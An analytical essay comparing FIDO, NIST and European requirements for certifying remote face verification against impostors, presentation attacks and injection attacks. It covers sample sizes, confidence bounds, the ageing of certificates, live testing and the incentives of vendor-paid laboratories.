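The FIDO Alliance certifies face verification at two levels. Under version 4.1 of its requirements, published in January 2025, both levels use the same attack tests and differ only in their accuracy tests. Level 1 requires a test with 25 people and an upper 80% confidence bound below 1 in 100 for the false accept rate (FAR). Level 2 requires 100 people and a bound below 1 in 3,000. For the false reject rate (FRR), the bound must be below 7%, or below 5% at Level 2 if the phone reads the reference image electronically.

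A hundred people are barely enough for Level 2. If none of the 4,950 pairs produces a false accept, the bound is 1.61/4,950, or 0.0325%, just under the limit of 0.0333%. With 98 people, the bound would exceed the limit even if there were no false accepts.

The volunteers are also easier to verify than many customers. They are all adults, they can practise first, and FIDO advises laboratories to leave out identical twins. Someone opening a bank account from home for the first time has had no practice, so a service may well refuse more genuine users than its certificate suggests.

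The attack tests use 15 people, 14 species and ten tries with each attack object, or 2,100 attacks in total. The IAPAR, the share of attacks the product accepts, has a limit of 7% for each species and must be below 4% overall. Without the overall limit, a product could accept 10 of the 150 attacks from every species, or 140 in all. The overall limit lowers the maximum to a little over 80, but a product could still accept ten attacks from each of eight species.

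Some rules make the test harder to pass. The laboratory must check the quality of each object before using it, for instance by showing that the object fools a system without attack detection, and must tailor four of the eight harder species to the product's technology. Other rules make it easier. The laboratory gives the vendor its recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing", so the vendor can build similar objects and train its detector on them. If the product doesn't react to a material at all, the laboratory may stop after three objects and record an IAPAR of 0%.

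FIDO's certification test doesn't include injection attacks. Instead, the vendor describes its defences in writing, and the laboratory confirms that the description meets the requirement. A product with well-documented defences that don't work could therefore pass. FIDO says that future versions could include penetration testing. The certificate also doesn't cover forged documents, which have a separate FIDO programme.

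### What one certificate discloses

iProov was the first vendor to be certified, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*. The FIDO Alliance (2024) certified iProov's Dynamic Liveness at Level 1, with photos of passports and driving licences as references. The certificate lists an FAR of 0.021%, an FRR of 0.14% and an IAPAR of 0.00%.

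Those are good results, but the certificate gives no sample sizes, so a buyer can't tell how much data they rest on. It also doesn't name the attack species or give the software version, although the FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024) lists the version among the details that a certificate will contain.

If 25 people made ten transactions each, a single refusal would give an FRR of 0.4%. An FRR of 0.14% requires roughly 700 transactions or more, so the laboratory must have tested more people than the minimum. It is unclear whether 0.021% is the measured FAR or its upper bound.

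Biometric Update also reports that certification requires at least 10,000 test verifications. Most of these are presumably computer comparisons between recordings of different people, because Level 2 requires only 1,000 genuine transactions and 2,100 attacks.

The word "level" can also mislead, because each scheme defines its own levels. Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium* reports a 0% APCER in "Level 5 assessments", a level that FIDO doesn't have. iProov (2025) describes its injection test as "CEN TS 18099 Level 4 (High)" on its website, but as "Level 2 (High)" in the copy of the announcement it published through Business Wire. Level 4 is on the laboratory's own scale, not the European one. This may be an innocent slip, but a bank that wrote "Level 4" into a contract wouldn't know what it was requiring.

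### What version 5.0 changes

Stephanie Schuckers, one of the editors of the FIDO requirements, outlined version 5.0 at a conference in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), Level 2 will require more test subjects and a lower maximum FAR and FRR, to bring the level closer to NIST's guidelines. The article gives no figures and mentions no change to the rule on injection attacks. In August 2026, FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed version 4.1 as active.

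If FIDO adopted NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 and kept its 80% bound, a laboratory that found no false accepts would need to have tested at least 180 people instead of 100. Existing certificates would still be based on the smaller test, so a buyer should check the requirements version on the certificate.

### What NIST requires

NIST published the final version of its identity proofing guidelines in July 2025. They are meant for US federal agencies and the companies that provide proofing services, but other organisations may follow them voluntarily. In the guidelines, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so the wording determines whether a defence against attacks is required or only recommended.

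A one-to-one matcher must have a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 or better and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1 in 100 or better. A FIDO Level 2 test is too small to show that a product meets the FMR limit. FIDO also asks vendors for their own evidence of a false accept rate (FAR) of 1 in 10,000, but one clause of version 4.1 makes this evidence mandatory at Level 2 and another makes it optional.

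NIST also requires that, with one fixed threshold, no group have an error rate more than 25% above the overall rate. If the overall FMR is 1 in 10,000, a group's may be at most 1.25 in 10,000. To measure a rate that low to within 25%, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 61 false matches, which means about 600,000 independent comparisons for each group. Only large collections of stored images can supply so many. The rule is also demanding, given that NIST's tests have found group rates hundreds of times the overall rate, though for groups defined partly by region of birth.

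Remote services must have an IAPAR below 7% against presentation attacks in tests that conform to ISO/IEC 30107-3. The biometric requirements don't prescribe any attack species, so a test with only printed photos could apparently satisfy them.

Automated software that checks physical documents is allowed to accept up to 10% of fraudulent ones, a much looser limit than the one for faces. Suppose an impostor forges a licence with his own photo and the victim's details. If the software accepts 10% of such forgeries, he has about a 10% chance of getting in, because his face will almost certainly match the photo. That is about a thousand times the chance a stranger would have with the victim's genuine licence.

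For injection attacks, NIST requires more than FIDO. Services must have technical controls that look for signs such as a virtual camera, an emulator or a modified phone. They must also analyse all submitted media for manipulation and test the analysis software on available fakes. They must document which kinds of fake they tested and what share they missed, and give this information to their business customers on request. But NIST sets no maximum miss rate, so a service that misses 60% of deepfakes can comply if it reports the figure.

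A detector's miss rate can be almost meaningless if the test uses the wrong fakes. Biometric Update quotes Schuckers as saying that most of the fakes in public benchmark datasets didn't match the person they were meant to imitate. A matcher would have rejected those anyway, so we learn little from them about how often the detector misses fakes that the matcher would accept.

NIST requires independent bodies to test the recognition and attack detection algorithms "periodically" but sets no interval. The service must publish the results, at least in summary, and must also assess performance under conditions similar to real use, including the devices its users are expected to have. NIST only recommends independent testing of the fraud defences, for example by a red team that plays the attacker.

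NIST says services should offer a *trusted referee*, someone trained to make risk-based decisions about applicants who can't complete the normal process. If a service offers referees to people who fail its fraud checks, it must tell the referee what those checks found. That prevents a referee from approving a convincing face without knowing that the software had detected an emulator. Every year, services must reassess how well their referees compare faces, but there is no minimum score.

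The guidelines require the service to give applicants a way to complain about refusals, delays and compromised accounts that is easy to find and use, and to assess whether the process resolves their problems. They don't set a deadline for answering complaints.

### The European position

TS 119 461, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, covers identity proofing for *trust services*, such as issuing certificates for electronic signatures. The second version, published in 2025, has a baseline and an extended level of proofing. The specification covers remote proofing with and without staff and requires providers to address both presentation and injection attacks. It applies to companies like the one in the Spanish face-swap case. EU law also requires qualified trust service providers to undergo an audit at least every 24 months, at their own expense. The audit can examine staff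 and procedures that a product test leaves out, but it doesn't by itself show how many masks or injected videos would get through.

The EU's AI Act contains little about the security of one-to-one checks. In the text adopted in 2024, the list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The biometric category therefore doesn't subject a bank's face check to the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include resistance to adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

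The Act's recitals treat verification differently because it affects fundamental rights less than identifying many people who aren't taking part in the process. That is a reasonable view of surveillance, but it has nothing to do with how easily an impostor can open an account, so a vendor's statement that its product is "not high-risk under the AI Act" gives the product's legal category and is no evidence that it resists fraud. The exclusion also covers only systems whose "sole purpose" is verification. If the same software infers emotions or searches for faces on a watchlist, the provider has to assess those functions separately.

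### What the rules leave out

FIDO and NIST have the most detailed requirements for face checks, and they differ on almost every point:

| | FIDO 4.1, Level 2 | NIST, final 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers accepted | FAR below 1 in 3,000, at the 80% bound | FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better |
| Genuine users refused | FRR below 5% or 7%, at the 80% bound | FNMR of 1 in 100 or better |
| Presentation attacks | At most 7% per species, below 4% overall | Below 7% |
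| Injection attacks | Written description of defences | Controls and tests, no pass mark |
| Differences between groups | Optional test of refusals | At most 25% worse than overall |
| Human fallback | No requirement | Recommended |
| Publication | Vendor decides | At least a summary |

FIDO uses an 80% confidence bound to allow for sampling error in the accuracy results, but not in the attack results. For attacks, the laboratory compares the raw count with the limit, although a test with 15 people gives much less certainty than one with 100. NIST states no confidence level for its biometric limits.

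None of these regimes requires a service to estimate how many attacks will succeed in a year. European trust service providers must assess their risks and accept those that remain, but they don't have to express the result as a number of frauds. A service can comply without knowing how often its most confident acceptances are wrong or measuring how many impostors get past the software and the human fallback combined. Neither FIDO nor NIST requires an adaptive search for perturbations that fool the matcher, or a test of how long the service would take to notice and stop a new attack.

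A limit on yearly fraud or a compulsory list of test perturbations would be hard to write into a rule. Nobody knows the share of attacks well enough to set the limit, and developers would quickly train their systems on the listed perturbations. A rule could still require a service to estimate its yearly fraud and publish its assumptions.

### When a certificate stops being evidence

Under the FIDO Alliance's policy, a face certificate lasts three years from issue. iProov's certificate runs for three and a half years, from July 2024 to January 2028. The evidence behind a certificate can become outdated long before the certificate expires.

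A vendor that retrains its software every three months will release about 12 versions in three years, and the laboratory may have tested only one of them. Retraining can improve detection of deepfakes but worsen detection of masks. NIST expects services to have a policy for telling their business customers about changes to biometric algorithms.

FIDO certifies a product at a particular threshold, called an *operating point*, and charges for each one. A bank that lowers the threshold because too many customers complain no longer has the certified system, even if the code is unchanged.

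Test results from one device may not hold on a new one, because phones process pictures in different ways and an update can change the processing. In the DHS tests, one product refused a much larger share of genuine users on iPhones than on Android phones.

**A new attack** can make the evidence out of date even if the product hasn't changed. Suppose an effective new method appears at random times, once every two years on average. The chance that none has appeared is 61% after one year, 22% after three and 17% after three and a half. The two-year average is invented, but even if the true average were five years, the chance after three would be only 55%.

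The FIDO Alliance has rules on which changes to biometric components built into login devices need a new test. A new sensor with changed software requires a new certification. If only the software changes and the change affects matching, the laboratory can run the new version on data from the earlier test, provided the vendor never received that data. For minor software changes that don't affect matching, the vendor's own written justification is enough. The software rows in the rules' table refer only to matching performance, so it isn't clear which row applies to a retrained attack detector, although that is the change most likely to matter to an attacker.

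A vendor can quickly check whether an update has made a product worse by testing it on old recordings of attacks. If the previous version caught all 2,000 recorded attacks and the new one misses 50, the vendor finds out before release. Recordings can't properly test an active check, because the person in them is responding to an earlier prompt. They also contain no attacks invented since they were made. A sensible schedule would therefore include a test on recordings after every update, and a live attack test after major changes and at fixed intervals.

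### Testing the live service

Even frequent laboratory tests don't show how the system performs on the bank's own servers, with its own threshold and fallback. The bank can find out by planting test attacks among real applications. It pays volunteers to let a test team impersonate them, sends the attacks through the normal channels and cancels any account opened this way. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, as with morphs planted in a passport officer's work.

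Planted attacks can reveal a sudden failure quickly. Suppose the bank sends 30 a day and its system normally accepts 1% of them, but a faulty update raises the share to 10%. If the bank investigates whenever two or more succeed in a day, and the attacks are independent, it has about an 82% chance of noticing on the first day. At the normal rate, the same rule would give a false alarm about once a month. Thirty attacks from a single species would not show whether the system still detects the others, so the team needs to rotate through several.

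The test team still uses attacks it already knows. A *bounty*, a reward for anyone who demonstrates a working attack, brings in people with other ideas and lets them adapt their attacks to the product. But a $20,000 reward will mainly attract honest researchers if a criminal could make $50,000 a day from the same attack by opening 50 accounts and making $1,000 from each. An unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret because the bank doesn't know how many people tried. An unclaimed bounty is better evidence if participants register and record the time they spend.

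Fraud reports are the third source, and the only one that covers attacks by real criminals. NIST requires services to run a fraud management programme, monitor how well their fraud checks work, and give victims a way to report fraud. Services must also tell their business customers about suspected and confirmed fraud, and those customers should report back the results of their own investigations. A face verification company often learns that it accepted an impostor only when the bank finds an unpaid loan.

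### Why successful attacks go missing

A blocked attack leaves an alarm in the log, but a successful one looks like an ordinary customer. Suppose a service faces 1,000 attacks, blocks 900 and accepts 100. If only 20 of the successes ever come to light, its records contain 920 attacks, and the apparent miss rate is 20/920, or 2.2%, instead of 10%. In general, if the true miss rate is $m$ and a share $d$ of the successful attacks is later discovered, the service sees

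$$\frac{md}{1-m+md}$$

A failing detector can make the threat appear to shrink. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 50% while the number of attempted attacks stayed at 1,000, the number blocked would fall from 900 to 500. A manager who looked only at blocked attacks would see a 44% decline and might conclude that criminals were attacking less.

The bias also affects retraining. A vendor that trains its detector on known attacks has many examples of attacks the detector already catches and few of those it misses. The detector's results on that data keep improving, while the attacks that work stay out of the training set.

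Discovering more frauds reduces the bias. NIST requires services to notify people at a validated address when someone has completed identity proofing in their name, and to explain how to dispute it. This works well if the notice reaches the victim, but badly if the impostor controls the address or phone number. If the identity is invented, there is no victim to complain, so the fraud may be discovered only through unpaid debts.

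Two searches can give a rough estimate of the total number of frauds. Suppose complaints reveal 40 frauds, an investigation of reused devices reveals 30, and 12 appear in both lists. The investigation found 12 of the 40 known from complaints, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all frauds, there were about 100, of which about 42 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes the two searches are independent, and the estimate will be too low if careful criminals avoid both complaints and reused devices.

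Loan fraud may also take months to be reported, so the latest month nearly always looks better than it was. The bank should compare each month's applications after the same delay, for example six months.

### Vendor-paid tests and unpublished reports

The vendor signs the contract with a FIDO laboratory, sees the report before FIDO does and decides who else may read it. The laboratory may not give it to anyone else. This arrangement has advantages. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* cites independent validation, the chance to find and fix weaknesses, and a single certification that serves many customers. If 200 banks each commissioned their own test of the same product, they would spend a lot of money to learn much the same thing. Confidentiality also makes vendors more willing to reveal how their defences work, and it keeps descriptions of successful attacks away from criminals.

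As safeguards, FIDO accredits the laboratories, approves the test plan and the attack species, and reviews the report before it issues a certificate. For software tested in remote mode, only the laboratory may have access to the product during the test. The laboratory also logs every interaction. FIDO Alliance staff can inspect the log, but the vendor can't have it.

One reason to doubt certification is that laboratories depend on vendors for their income, and a laboratory with a reputation for failing products may lose customers to a more lenient rival. No public evidence shows that FIDO laboratories go easy on products to keep customers, but outsiders can't easily check because the laboratories' reports are unpublished.

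Repeated testing is a problem even if every laboratory is honest. If a product has an even chance of passing because its true IAPAR for one species is right at the limit, a vendor that tested it three times would have about an 88% chance of at least one pass, and could mention only the success. FIDO should notice repeated attempts within its own scheme, because the laboratory has to send it the report. Nobody receives all the reports when several laboratories run private tests under different methods.

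The FIDO Alliance's policy also requires the laboratory, the vendor and FIDO to agree, before testing begins, that they see no obvious obstacle to certification. This saves time, but it screens out products that seem likely to fail, so a high pass rate wouldn't show that most products on the market are secure.

Vendors also help write the rules. The FIDO Alliance lists an iProov employee among the editors of version 4.0.1, along with people from Amazon, a university and FIDO itself. iProov was also the first company to get a certificate. This isn't evidence of favouritism. These companies have much of the expertise on face attacks, and rules written without them might be easier to evade. But a vendor has little reason to propose a test that its own product would fail.

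A vendor-paid test is worth having as a filter because it can keep out products that accept a printed photo as a real face, and it costs the buyer nothing directly. It is weak evidence for choosing between products that passed, because the differences are in the unpublished part of the results. Government tests such as the Rally are better for comparing products, since every system faces the same attacks and DHS publishes both good and bad results, although it identifies the systems only by alias.

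A large buyer can also solve much of the problem by contract. FIDO lets the vendor disclose the full report, so a bank can insist on reading it before buying, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The contract could also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model or threshold, and let the bank plant its own test attacks. A small credit union has less bargaining power, but several could ask for these terms together.
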